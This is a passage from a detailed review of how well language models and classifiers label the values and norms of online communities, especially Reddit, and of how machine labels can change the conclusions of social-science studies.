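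Even people's own general values are a weak guide to their judgements of particular cases. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Participants completed a questionnaire about their values, then ranked the values that mattered to them in specific situations. When used to predict which of two values a person would rank higher, the questionnaire was right about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

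Countries are also poor stand-ins for online communities. On the same questionnaire, Yao and colleagues measured an average difference of 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures. Members of a subreddit chose to join it, so they are a much less random sample of a country than an age group is. r/RoastMe and a support forum for depression could draw most of their members from the same country and still have opposite norms about insults.

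Researchers sometimes treat subreddits as if they were countries. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) used posts from 57 subreddits to represent seven countries. They began their search with subreddits named r/Ask plus a country or nationality, where foreigners may ask many of the questions.

### Studies that connect surveys with labelling

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) provides the best evidence that survey-based cultural groupings help to predict human labels. It re-analyses eight datasets of ratings for safety, offensiveness and similar qualities, including D3CODE and CREHate. It groups countries using a map based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. The map places countries on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from an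 emphasis on survival to one on self-expression, and divides them into cultural zones.

In six of the eight, a rater's cultural zone improved predictions of their ratings after the model had accounted for the text, the individual rater and demographics. The effect was small, reducing the variation between raters by less than 5 percent on average. The zones also reflect shared history and religion, so the result doesn't show that the surveyed values themselves cause the differences.

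Saakyan and colleagues also divided the map into four quarters and looked for items that a majority in only one quarter would probably consider unsafe. These made up roughly 10 percent of items in most of the datasets, or about 3 percent under a stricter threshold. One comment began "Disgusting!" and asked how long the Roman Catholic Church would take to wise up. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. Some items would divide the quarters by chance, because a quarter needed only three ratings to count.

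Models did not reliably predict each quarter's verdict. Saakyan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash and trained two smaller models for the task. On D3CODE, none consistently did better than a program that always answered "unsafe".

Findings that link countries' values to ratings can depend on which countries are included. Davani and colleagues compared D3CODE ratings with a published index of each country's cultural similarity to the United States. Raters from more similar countries tended to find comments less offensive, but the relationship was statistically significant only when the researchers left out China.

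Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026), in *CuBEs*, had five people in each of 12 countries judge chatbot transcripts, for example on whether the chatbot had encouraged a delusion. The majority answer was the same in all 12 countries on only one of 11 questions. Some of this disagreement is due to chance, because each country had so few raters. If 70 percent of people in every country would answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question, the majority of raters would answer "yes" in all 12 countries only about 12 percent of the time. Four models that judged the same transcripts agreed best with the countries whose raters agreed most with one another, so part of the models' apparent cultural error may come from disagreement within countries.

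A more direct test is to train models on survey answers and see whether their labels improve. *CultureLLM* (2024) argues that answers to the World Values Survey should help a model recognise hate speech in a given society, because they record attitudes towards minorities and may reflect how far that society tolerates offensive language.

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, tested this expectation with small open models. They trained a separate version of each model on survey answers from each of ten cultures, then had every version label texts from all ten as offensive or not, using 59 datasets. If survey values guided the labels, the version trained on Korean answers should have done best on Korean texts. Their measure of this was

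score = average over cultures of (F1 of the culture's own version / best F1 of any version)

A score of 1 means each culture's own version was always best. The scores were 0.76 for Llama-3.1 8B, 0.81 for Gemma-2 9B and 0.92 for Qwen2.5 7B. Even 0.92 is weak evidence of cultural knowledge, because ten versions that performed about equally well would also score close to 1. Training on the survey raised the base Llama model's average F1 from 24 to 27, but Adilazuarda and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following, since the model also gave fewer invalid answers. For the instruction-tuned Llama, average F1 fell from 30 to 28. Adding descriptions of local etiquette to the survey data raised Llama's score on the first measure to 0.89, which suggests that concrete examples are more useful than abstract values. Because accuracy was so low, the results may not apply to the leading models.

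None of these studies tests whether a model makes more labelling errors in the communities whose norms it misjudges. A researcher could test this in the fifty subreddits by surveying members about how acceptable mock insults and blunt corrections are, having a model estimate each subreddit's average answers, and comparing the model's labels with members' labels on real comments. Labelling errors shrink the measured differences between communities even when the error rates are the same in each. The test would show whether a model's tendency to overestimate how similar societies are shrinks those differences further.

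## Studies that label the values of Reddit communities

Researchers can't survey the members of thousands of communities, so some try to infer a community's values from what its members post and upvote. A comment's score is its upvotes (clicks of approval) minus its downvotes (clicks of disapproval). These studies cover far more communities than studies that recruit members as raters, but a person or a model still has to decide which value each comment expresses, and someone has to check those decisions.

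### Where the labels for ten values came from

In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) scored 11,616 subreddits on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include tradition, conformity, security and benevolence. They collected about 8.9 million posts and comments from 2022 with at least ten upvotes each. One classifier estimated whether a text expressed each value, and another estimated whether the text was for or against it. A subreddit's score is the average over up to 1,000 of its texts. By this measure, r/vegan and r/AbolishTheMonarchy are strongly against conformity.

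Both classifiers learned from ValueNet, an existing dataset of 21,374 one-sentence descriptions of social situations. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) built it by asking MTurk workers whether each situation would promote a given value, harm it or have nothing to do with it. To qualify, workers had to give the answers that two PhD students had agreed on for the test questions, and 443 of 681 passed. Four of them judged each situation, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.48, and Qiu and colleagues kept only the situations on which at least three agreed.

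Both filters are sensible, since careless workers are common and the researchers wanted widely shared attitudes, but they also remove disagreement. A worker who understood the task but disagreed with the two students could fail the test, and a situation that split the workers evenly never reached the classifier.

The classifier that detects values was also trained on 5,270 short arguments from *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022). Three crowd workers marked each argument for 54 fine-grained values. All but 250 of the arguments came from an American collection in which crowd workers argued for and against 71 controversial proposals. The rest came from African, Chinese and Indian sources, and Kiesel and colleagues warn that these are for testing classifiers and don't represent the cultures.

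Borenstein and colleagues used only ValueNet to train the classifier that decides whether a text supports or opposes a value. Their reports that a forum opposes a value therefore depend on the judgments of 443 MTurk workers, who were screened against two students. The workers were not chosen for their knowledge of r/vegan or any other forum. This may not matter for a request for prayers, which most readers would connect with tradition, but it could matter a good deal for an in-joke.

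### Three authors and 150 texts

To test the classifiers on Reddit, three of the paper's authors annotated 50 sets of three texts, five sets for each value, ranking the texts in each set by how strongly they expressed the value. In every set, the classifier had given one text a probability above 0.8 of expressing the value, one a middling probability and one a probability below 0.2.

Borenstein and colleagues compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which for three texts without ties is

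correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 4

The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and 0.5 when two neighbouring texts are swapped. The annotators' rankings correlated with one another at 0.63 on average, and the classifier's rankings correlated with the annotators' averaged ranking at 0.51. The classifier therefore did about as well as if it had swapped one neighbouring pair in every set. However, the sets were easier to rank than ordinary Reddit posts because the classifier's scores for the three texts were far apart. It was better at picking out the most relevant text, scoring 0.87 out of 1.

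Two annotators also labelled 200 texts as for the value, against it or neither. Their kappa was 0.47 overall, 0.77 for hedonism and −0.27 for self-direction, which is worse than chance, though the figures for individual values rest on only 20 texts each. They discussed their disagreements to agree on a gold label for every text, and the classifier scored an F1 of 0.72 against those labels. This test excluded texts labelled "neither", which often had nothing to do with the value. In the full analysis, the classifier labels such texts as for or against the value, and they count towards the subreddit's score.

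*Whose Values?* (2025) criticises research on detecting Schwartz's values for assuming that each text has one unambiguous correct label. Borenstein and colleagues told their annotators that many cases had no single correct answer, but the tests still required one ranking and one label per text. Borenstein's doctoral thesis, *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2024), which includes the study, argues that apparent noise can record several valid readings by people of different backgrounds. The study's annotators were three co-authors working from the same table of definitions, so they are unlikely to have supplied many such readings.

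### Complaining about a breach and rejecting a value

The annotators' instructions also defined "against" broadly, so that a text counts as against a value if it opposes the value or describes someone disregarding it. In one of the paper's examples, a comment mentions a police report of a man beating his girlfriend, and the classifier labels the comment as against conformity, which in Schwartz's theory includes restraint from harming others. The commenter was probably condemning the man.

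This helps to explain some odd results. The subreddit r/migraine ranks among those most opposed to hedonism, though its members are presumably describing a lack of pleasure rather than objecting to it. The subreddit r/monarchism often discusses tradition and is labelled as opposed to it. Its members may be criticising tradition, but they may equally be complaining that people no longer respect it.

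The result for r/vegan is ambiguous in the same way. Borenstein and colleagues plausibly take it to mean that vegans challenge the status quo, but posts about rude relatives would push the score in the same direction. It also matters whose expectations count, because a dinner guest who refuses the roast goes against the expectations of the other diners but meets those of r/vegan.

The checks could not have exposed this problem, because the annotators applied the same broad rule as the classifier, and adding annotators with the same instructions would not have helped. Members of r/vegan might have contradicted or confirmed the labels if asked to say in their own words what a sample of posts was for or against. The study therefore does not demonstrate a cultural bias, but its checks could not have detected one.

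Borenstein and colleagues also found that, across the subreddits of the 50 US states, their score for tradition correlated with survey measures of conservatism (0.55) and religiosity (0.63). This is reasonable evidence that the classifier recognises talk about tradition in American English. But the score measures only how often tradition comes up, so a forum where people mostly criticise their church would also score high.

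The researchers translated posts from the national subreddits of 32 countries into English and compared all ten values with questionnaire results. The average correlation was −0.03, and correlations for individual values ranged from −0.31 to 0.22. With this few countries, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.18 in either direction, so none of the ten stands out. The lack of correlation could come from labels learned from mostly American arguments, from translation, or from differences between a country's Reddit users and its survey respondents. Borenstein and colleagues also suggest that people behave differently online, and they advise against treating values found on Reddit as a stand-in for a country's values.

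### GPT-4o's words for what people upvote

A classifier with ten categories can find only those ten values. In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2024; conference paper 2026), Goyal, Lambert and colleagues instead let GPT-4o name values in its own words. They used 16,000 comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, all in the top 5 percent of their subreddit by score. For each comment, they gave GPT-4o the subreddit's description, the comment and the one before it, and asked for up to three qualities that might explain the upvotes. After merging similar words, they had 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022.

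The researchers sorted the values by how many communities shared them, much as Chandrasekharan and colleagues had sorted the norms behind removed comments. Two values appeared in at least three quarters of the subreddits in both years. GPT-4o labeled 42 percent of the comments with "humor" and 48 percent with "relatable".

Part of this uniformity could come from the prompt, which gave GPT-4o a list of the words it had already used and asked it to reuse them where it could. This keeps the vocabulary manageable, but it also makes GPT-4o more likely to choose a general word from the list over a specific new one. A shared complaint about a game's latest update and a shared fear of being cheated on can then both be labeled "relatable". When the researchers repeated the extraction with Gemma 3, an open model from Google, they got nearly the same values. Since different models make many of the same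 errors, this agreement is better evidence that the procedure is stable than that the words are right.

GPT-4o could also answer "N/A" to mark a comment as deserving downvotes. It did so for 135 of the 16,000 comments (less than 1 percent), although voters had approved of all of them. When the researchers sorted its explanations, the most common reason was offensive language (58 comments), followed by personal attacks (25). The prompt had already stated that every comment was popular, so the low rate of "N/A" answers is weak evidence of how often the model's judgments differ from a community's.

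### Relatable to whom?

To check GPT-4o's labels, two annotators read 160 of the comments, two from each subreddit, and judged whether each comment showed the values the model had assigned to it. They accepted 77 percent of the values on average, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.61. They disagreed most about "relatable", and excluding that value raised alpha to 0.73.

Goyal and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the value's subjectivity. A more exact explanation is that "relatable", unlike "concise", depends on whom the comment is relatable to, and the label doesn't specify this. One of the popular comments comes from r/2007scape, a forum about the online game RuneScape, and its writer misses the excitement of playing as a child. An annotator who never played might reject "relatable" because the comment means nothing to them. Another might accept it because other players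 would recognise the feeling, or because the writer is sympathising with the person they are replying to. These annotators would disagree even though both understood the comment.

If "relatable" means that members of r/2007scape relate to the comment, both GPT-4o and two outsiders can only guess whether it applies. GPT-4o could base its guess on the comment's popularity, which was information it had, because people tend to upvote what they relate to. The label therefore adds little to the fact that the comment was popular. Dropping "relatable" from the calculation improves the agreement figure, but it excludes the value that GPT-4o used most and that depends most on who is reading.

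### Accepting a label and choosing one

Goyal and colleagues had annotators accept or reject the model's labels. This is a useful test of whether a model produces unsupported labels, and GPT-4o failed it on nearly a quarter of the values. It is a weaker test than having people label the same comments without seeing the model's labels.

Suppose six of the 72 values could fairly describe a comment, and the model and a person each pick three. If the person sees the model's three first and accepts them all, the model scores 100 percent. If the person instead chooses independently from the same six, the two lists share only one and a half values on average. The model's labels are defensible, as the perfect score shows, but someone else could have described the community quite differently.

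Asking raters to accept or reject a model's labels also can't reveal values missing from those labels. Suppose members of a forum read mock insults as affection, but the model labels them all "humor". An outsider will accept "humor" every time, since the insults are funny, and affection will never appear among the forum's values. To discover the omission, a researcher would need members to label the comments without seeing the model's labels. Munir and colleagues noted in their review that people tend to go along with a plausible suggestion when they see one. This tendency would raise the acceptance rate further.

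The practice remains common. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava et al., 2026), a study of 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI, two researchers marked a model's labels as correct or incorrect. For five of the six features, they marked between 80 and 100 percent of the labels correct. For the sixth, which identified who had been using the AI tool, they marked 67 percent correct and agreed with each other least.

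As a further check, Goyal and colleagues point out that the rules of r/depression and r/Showerthoughts forbid giving advice, and that GPT-4o did not find the value "guidance" in either. But "guidance" appeared in no more than 20 of the 80 subreddits, so two subreddits chosen at random would both lack it more than half the time. The researchers had also excluded comments removed by moderators, so much of the forbidden advice was gone before GPT-4o read the comments. As with the Schwartz scores, none of this shows that the labels favour one culture's idea of a good comment. But if they did, an annotator who shared that idea would accept them, and the study would look the same.

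### Predicting a community's votes

Another kind of test uses no human annotators and measures whether a model can predict how a community scored comments. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) built one from 75,000 comments in 15 subreddits on gaming, science, advice, politics and general questions. For each subreddit, they took 2,500 comments from the top 5 percent by score, labelled HIGH, and 2,500 from below the 70th percentile, labelled LOW.

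They report results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a method gives a randomly chosen HIGH comment a better score than a randomly chosen LOW one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ranking comments from most to least polite by a toxicity score | 0.45 |
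| GPT-5-mini, plain prompt | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o, told the subreddit and the preceding comment | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), trained on votes | 0.65 |
| ModernBERT, trained on all 15 subreddits together | 0.73 |
| ModernBERT, trained separately for each subreddit | 0.74 |

ModernBERT is an encoder, a small model that turns text into numbers for a classifier and doesn't write text. It did much better than the prompted models, and asking those to reason step by step did not help. Popular comments were slightly more toxic than unpopular ones, so inoffensiveness did not predict popularity. The earlier study had similarly found that in 2022, comments that measured higher on politeness and support were less likely to score highly in 41 of the 50 subreddits with a clear result.

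The gap between 0.62 and 0.74 overstates the encoder's advantage, however. The prompted models answered only HIGH or LOW, and for such answers the AUROC reduces to

AUROC = (share of HIGH comments marked HIGH + share of LOW comments marked LOW) / 2

When the only possible answers are HIGH and LOW, most pairs of comments tie, whereas the encoder gives graded scores and rarely produces ties. If the encoder's scores follow bell curves, reducing them to HIGH or LOW would lower an AUROC of 0.74 to about 0.68. Roughly half of the gap could therefore come from using two labels instead of graded scores.

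The table is also weaker evidence than it first seems that each community needs its own model, because training on all 15 together lowered the encoder's score by only 0.01. That small drop hides some real differences between the communities. The separate models learned from about 4,000 comments each, a fifteenth of what the joint model had, and still scored slightly higher. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues also examined a simpler classifier and found that supportive and polite language predicted approval in the advice forums but disapproval in the gaming ones.

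### Does asking for the "top 5%" inflate the misses?

The paper's most striking claim is that models given plain prompts discard over 80 percent of the comments that communities value. But every prompt asked whether the comment would probably be in the top 5 percent of upvotes, and nobody told the models that half of the test comments were.

This mismatch can have a large effect on the miss rate. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a judge who ranks comments as well as the best encoder, but takes the question literally and marks only the most promising 5 percent of ordinary comments as HIGH, would miss about 79 percent of the true top comments. If told that half of the comments were HIGH, the same judge would miss about 32 percent.

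The models' answers fit this explanation. The reported AUROC and F1 scores allow an estimate of how often each model answered HIGH:

| Model, plain prompt | HIGH comments marked HIGH | LOW comments marked HIGH | HIGH comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 13% | 71% |
| GPT-5-mini | 12% | 6% | 88% |

HIGH means the top 5 percent of comments. On ordinary comments, GPT-5-mini would answer HIGH about 6 percent of the time and GPT-4o about 14 percent, so neither is stricter than the question requires. The claim that such models are too conservative therefore depends heavily on the half-and-half sample. The models are still poor at telling the two kinds of comment apart. In that sample, GPT-5-mini applied the HIGH label to twice as many HIGH comments as LOW ones, but in a real thread, where few comments are HIGH, more than eight out of nine of the comments it labeled HIGH would be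 mislabeled.

The wording does not fully explain the misses, because prompts that also listed Schwartz's values or asked for reasoning cut the miss rate by nearly 30 percentage points while still mentioning the top 5 percent. Goyal, Zhan and colleagues also tried defining HIGH as the top 10 percent and the top 1 percent, and the methods ranked in the same order, which supports the ranking but not the miss rate. A cleaner test would show a model one popular and one unpopular comment and ask which had the higher score.

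The researchers also read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes. The model had rejected short jokes as low effort, swearing as unprofessional and a gaming forum's memes as irrelevant. Outsiders misjudge the same kinds of remarks in other studies, so the finding is believable. It would be stronger if the researchers had also reported how often GPT-4o accepted short jokes and swearing.

All the comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, and the communities may have changed since. The prompted models were GPT-4o, its smaller version and GPT-5-mini, all well behind the leading models of late 2026. The finding that small models trained on votes outperform large models without that training may hold for longer than the exact scores, because a subreddit's votes contain information that its description does not.

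### The right amount of sarcasm in the wrong places

In *Handle with Care*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) asked models to write a community's reaction to a news story instead of judging existing comments. Their benchmark, CARE, covers 207 subreddits and 2,166 news articles about COVID-19 from 2020. The real reactions are the highest-scoring direct replies to each post, up to five per post and 9,947 in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote one comment per post under three conditions. The prompt included only the article, the article and the subreddit's name, or the article and the subreddit's name and description with an instruction to reason first.

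GPT-5 then described the tone of each real and simulated comment with one adjective. A simulated comment counted as a match if at least one real comment on the same post had the same tone.

| Model and prompt | Sarcastic comments | Tone matches a real reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Real reactions | 22% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, article only | 37% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with name | 30% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with name, description and reasoning | 22% | 31% |
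| Gemini 3.1 Pro, article only | 35% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with name | 28% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with name, description and reasoning | 23% | 31% |

With the fullest prompt, both models produced almost exactly the real share of sarcasm, but they matched the tone of reactions to particular stories no better than with the article alone. The overall shares can match almost by chance, even when the reactions to individual stories don't. For example, if each of 100 stories has one real and one simulated reaction, and 22 of each kind are sarcastic with no connection between them, both reactions would be sarcastic for only about five stories.

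Naming the community helped a little in some cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ordering of posts from negative to positive correlated with the real ordering at 0.13 without the subreddit's name and 0.34 with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained much less, from 0.27 to 0.31. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Wen and colleagues found that naming the community improved the match in tone for 79 subreddits and worsened it for 85, which they interpret as a sign that the benefits are uneven. But each subreddit had only about ten posts, so one changed answer moves its score by about ten points, and many of these gains and losses are probably due to chance.

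Predicting a reaction is harder than recognizing one in an existing comment, so a model that fails at CARE might still label real comments well. But CARE is relevant to validating labels, because a researcher who checks only whether a model finds the right share of sarcastic comments in a forum could approve labels attached to the wrong comments. That would invalidate any analysis of what provokes sarcasm there.

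The share of sarcasm in the real comments is itself GPT-5's estimate. If GPT-5 mislabels the flat humour of a veterans' forum as sarcasm, that estimate will be too high, and a simulation that imitates the forum badly could match it better than one that imitates the forum well. Three annotators checked GPT-5's adjectives for one comment from each subreddit and accepted 96.6 percent as plausible, but their alpha was only 0.381. Wen and colleagues correctly explain that alpha falls when nearly every answer is the same. The low figure also reflects that the annotators, who rejected eight to ten labels each, often rejected different ones. The researchers decline to explain why some communities gained and others lost, saying that they lack the expertise across 207 communities. Judging whether a comment from each community is weary or sarcastic may require some of the same expertise.

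### Who votes, who stays silent and who has left

All four studies use upvotes to choose their texts, and two of them treat upvotes as evidence of what a community values. There are good reasons to do so. Votes come from the forum's readers rather than hired outsiders, exist for every comment, and work the same way in every subreddit. They also don't require anyone to define terms such as "hostile" or "relatable", and moderators use them to encourage behaviour they want.

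But any Reddit user can vote, whether or not they are a member of the community, and popular threads attract outsiders. Suppose that 200 regular members vote on a joke, 80 for and 120 against, and that 1,000 visitors vote 800 for and 200 against. The joke ends with a score of 560 and may reach the top 5 percent, although most of the regular members voted against it. The visitors don't represent people in general either. Rowe and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated.

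Votes can also contradict a forum's other norms. In the 2016 data, GPT-4o found humour among the upvoted comments of all 80 subreddits, including r/science and r/AskHistorians, which belong to the cluster whose moderators were deleting jokes in the same period. The model may have applied the label too broadly, or a few permitted jokes may have been enough to trigger it. Readers may also enjoy the jokes that moderators forbid, in which case removals and upvotes reflect the preferences of two different groups in the forum.

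A comment's score depends on more than approval. Early comments have longer to collect votes, visible ones collect more, and people tend to follow the votes already cast. A comment with 1,000 votes for and 1,000 against has the same score as one with no votes, so a sample of top comments misses what divides a community, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. Scores also leave out the views of people who read without voting.

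In both studies led by Goyal, the researchers also excluded comments from deleted accounts to protect the writers' privacy. The study of hidden values is also missing communities that Reddit had since banned. A member who deleted her account after months of abuse is therefore absent from the data on her forum's values, while the comments that drove her out may have high scores.

Training a model on votes therefore replaces the outsider's standard with that of the majority of voters. This is an improvement if the aim is to predict what a forum will upvote. But it repeats the problem of the majority label for members whose views rarely win, because the model learns to rank their comments low. The same problem would arise in measuring hostility, because a heavily upvoted insult is one that most voters enjoyed, and its target had at most one vote.

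## Re-running research analyses with machine labels

Biased labels matter most when they change a study's conclusions. To test for this, a researcher can relabel human-labelled texts with a language model and repeat the original analysis. Because only the labels differ, any change in the result must come from them.

### 2,361 hypotheses tested twice

The largest test of this kind is *Large Language Model Hacking*, in which Baumann and colleagues gathered 37 annotation tasks from 21 social science datasets. The tasks include labelling hate speech, politeness, humour and political ideology. Eighteen models produced 13 million labels, using five to seven prompts per task. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters.

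The researchers then wrote 2,361 hypotheses, each stating that a label is more common in one group of texts than in another. For example, one hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour manifestos. About half of the groupings came from information supplied with the texts, such as the author's gender, and the rest from keywords. For each hypothesis, the researchers ran a regression on the human labels and repeated it with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, for a total of 1.4 million regressions.

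They treated the result from the human labels as correct and counted four kinds of error. The last column shows the results when a program assigns labels at random.

| Error | Llama 3.2 1B | GPT-4o | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I: finds a significant difference where the human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Type II: misses a significant difference | 59% | 32% | 93% |
| Type S: finds a significant difference in the wrong direction | 16% | 4% | 4% |
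| Type M: average error in the size of a correctly detected difference | 77% | 41% | – |
| Overall risk | 50% | 31% | 53% |

The overall risk is

risk = (Type I + Type II + Type S) / 2

The paper's main finding is that machine labels lead to wrong conclusions in 31 to 50 percent of cases. This figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, so it is not the share of the 2,361 hypotheses that came out wrong. The smallest models did hardly better than random labels. GPT-4o did much better, but when analyses with its labels correctly detected a difference, they estimated its size to within 10 percent of the true value only 2.7 percent of the time.

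Counting errors by statistical significance can make small disagreements look large. A result usually counts as significant if its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance alone, is below 0.05. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the machine labels give 0.04, the evidence is nearly the same, but the study counts a false positive. Such cases were common, and the false positive rate approached 70 percent when the p-value from the human labels was just above 0.05. Errors were also frequent far from the threshold, so borderline cases explain only some of them.

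### What makes a wrong conclusion more likely

The risk varied by task, from 5 percent for detecting humour to over 65 percent for some models on ideology and framing. Accurate labels reduced the risk, but in one task it was still 50 percent with labels that had an F1 score of 0.93. Agreement among the human annotators did not predict the risk.

Baumann and colleagues used another regression to find out which features of an analysis predicted a wrong conclusion. Whether the human labels showed a significant difference accounted for 57 percent of the variation that the regression explained. The task accounted for 21 percent, distance from the significance threshold for 10 percent, the F1 score for 8 percent, and prompt style for well under 1 percent. But the regression explained only about 15 percent of the total variation, so a researcher could seldom tell in advance whether an analysis would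 go wrong.

No style of prompt was reliably safer, but changing the prompt or the model changed which conclusions came out wrong. By choosing among the models and prompts, a dishonest researcher could therefore produce a false positive for 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference. Of the real differences, the researcher could hide 98 percent and reverse 68 percent. The researcher also had at least 90 attempts at each hypothesis. With 90 independent tests and the usual 5 percent rate of false positives, at least one test would produce a false positive 99 percent of the time. Even with only the seven best models, a false positive was possible for 70 percent of the hypotheses.

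### Accurate labels with one-sided errors

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Eddie Yang and Dashun Wang use a simulation to show how a labeller can be right more than 90% of the time and still produce misleading results. They invented 10,000 patient records for a hypothetical study of whether a new antibiotic causes more bad reactions than an older drug. The true regression coefficient is 1.0, meaning the new drug multiplies the odds of a reaction by 2.7. Three simulated annotators then labelled the records.

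| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the truth) | 100% | 1.00 | 2.7 |
| Reverses 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 | 1.9 |
| Misses 25% of reactions to the new drug and 1% to the old | 93.6% | 0.37 | 1.4 |
| Misses 3% of reactions to the new drug and 30% to the old | 93.8% | 1.43 | 4.2 |

The annotator with random errors made more than twice as many mistakes as either of the others but distorted the estimate least. Its errors only pulled the estimate towards zero, although TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn that even random errors can exaggerate an effect in regressions with several explanatory variables. One-sided errors can exaggerate an effect in the simplest comparison, and the accuracy figures of 93.6 and 93.8 percent do not show the direction of the bias.

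Yang and Wang chose these error rates, so the simulation shows what can happen but not how often. They therefore re-ran the analyses of two published studies with labels from eight open models. One study was a trial of reading lessons with 5,494 American schoolchildren. When trained raters scored the children's social studies essays, the lessons had an effect of 0.44 on argumentative writing. With the models' scores, the effect was between 0.19 and 0.35. If random noise alone had caused the smaller effects, the model whose scores correlated best with the raters' should have come closest to 0.44. That model was gpt-oss-120B, with a correlation of 0.73, but its scores produced only a modest effect. Gemma 3 27B came closest, with a correlation of 0.65.

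The other study examined economic news on Russian state television. Labels from crowd workers had shown that the broadcasts linked Russian officials with good news more often than with bad. Two of the eight models, including Gemma 3 27B, gave the opposite result. A researcher who had chosen Gemma for its success with the essays would have reported that state television tended to blame officials.

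### Small models that err in opposite directions

Varun Kotte's *Two Wrongs, No Right* examines the direction of the errors more closely. Three open models, each with 7 billion parameters, labeled English tweets in six tasks. The table shows their results with a plain prompt on two of these tasks, hate speech and offensive language. In the hate speech task, 43 percent of the tweets had a gold label of hateful.

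| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets labelled hateful | All tweets labelled hateful | Offensive tweets missed | Other tweets labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 32% | 24% | 43% | 73% | 3% |
| Mistral | 5% | 60% | 75% | 31% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7% | 53% | 71% | 26% | 18% |

Zephyr avoided the label "offensive", while Mistral and Qwen2.5 used "hateful" far too often. Switching between these models partway through a study could create a false trend, much as Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective could.

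On hate speech, Zephyr's misses and false alarms happened to cancel, so its total was exactly right. That depends on how many of the tweets are hateful. In a forum where 10 percent of comments are hateful, the same error rates would give

0.684 × 0.10 + 0.239 × 0.90 = 28 percent

A researcher who checked only the total in the original sample would have approved a model that nearly triples the rate in a calmer forum.

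All three models also made opinions about abortion look milder. In a set of 280 tweets, 67.5 percent opposed abortion according to the gold labels. That share was 27.9 percent with Zephyr's labels and 43.9 percent with either Mistral's or Qwen2.5's. All three models overused the label for tweets that take no side. Prompts that stressed safety and fairness lowered Mistral's figure to 37.1 percent, and letting it reason first raised the figure to 53.9 percent.

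Kotte warns that these error rates may not apply to larger models. Baumann and colleagues found that in the Llama family, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell from 50 percent at 1 billion parameters to 37 percent at 8 billion and 32 percent at 70 billion. Error rates from small models therefore probably overstate how often larger ones fail. The direction of small models' errors is an even poorer guide to larger models, since the three small models discussed above are the same size and err in different directions. Larger models can also disagree in direction, as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 did when they labelled distress in six subreddits. None of these re-analyses used the leading models of late 2026, which may have much lower error rates.

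### Rohingya refugees and their hosts

The re-analyses described so far measure overall error, not harm to particular communities. Baumann and colleagues compared groups of texts, some defined by the author's gender, but did not report whether the models misrepresented some groups more than others. They also removed texts on which annotators disagreed, which are the ones communities are most likely to read differently. Some disagreement remained in the two politeness tasks, where alpha was 0.26 and 0.38. Kotte treated the tweets in each task as one population. Yang and Wang studied schoolchildren and news about officials, and did not examine whether the errors affected a particular social group.

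In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) compared errors between communities. They used 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, and Bangladeshis living nearby discussed their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had labelled 789 of the interviews. ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 labelled the same interviews for 19 themes, such as religious hopes or low ambitions for a child's education.

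For many of the themes, the models' errors depended on the speaker's traits, including refugee status, sex and education. The researchers also trained small classifiers on the sociologists' labels, and their errors were related to such traits for only one theme, about what chance alone would produce in 19 tests.

ChatGPT's labels would have changed the study's description of these families. In the sociologists' labels, secular hopes were 1.2 times as common as religious ones, but in ChatGPT's they were about three times as common. With the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions significantly more often than their hosts did, but not with ChatGPT's. Parents instead appeared to have lower ambitions when their eldest child was a boy.

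This is good evidence that machine labels can misrepresent a particular community, although Ashwin and colleagues did not study how being misrepresented would affect the refugees. Translation may have caused part of the problem, because the models read machine translations into English, and the interviews held in Rohingya had already been translated into Bengali. The models also date from 2023. The small classifiers had an advantage because they had learned from hundreds of interviews labelled by the same sociologists whose labels served as the standard. Neither the refugees nor their hosts checked whether the sociologists had understood them correctly.

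### Correcting an estimate with a random sample

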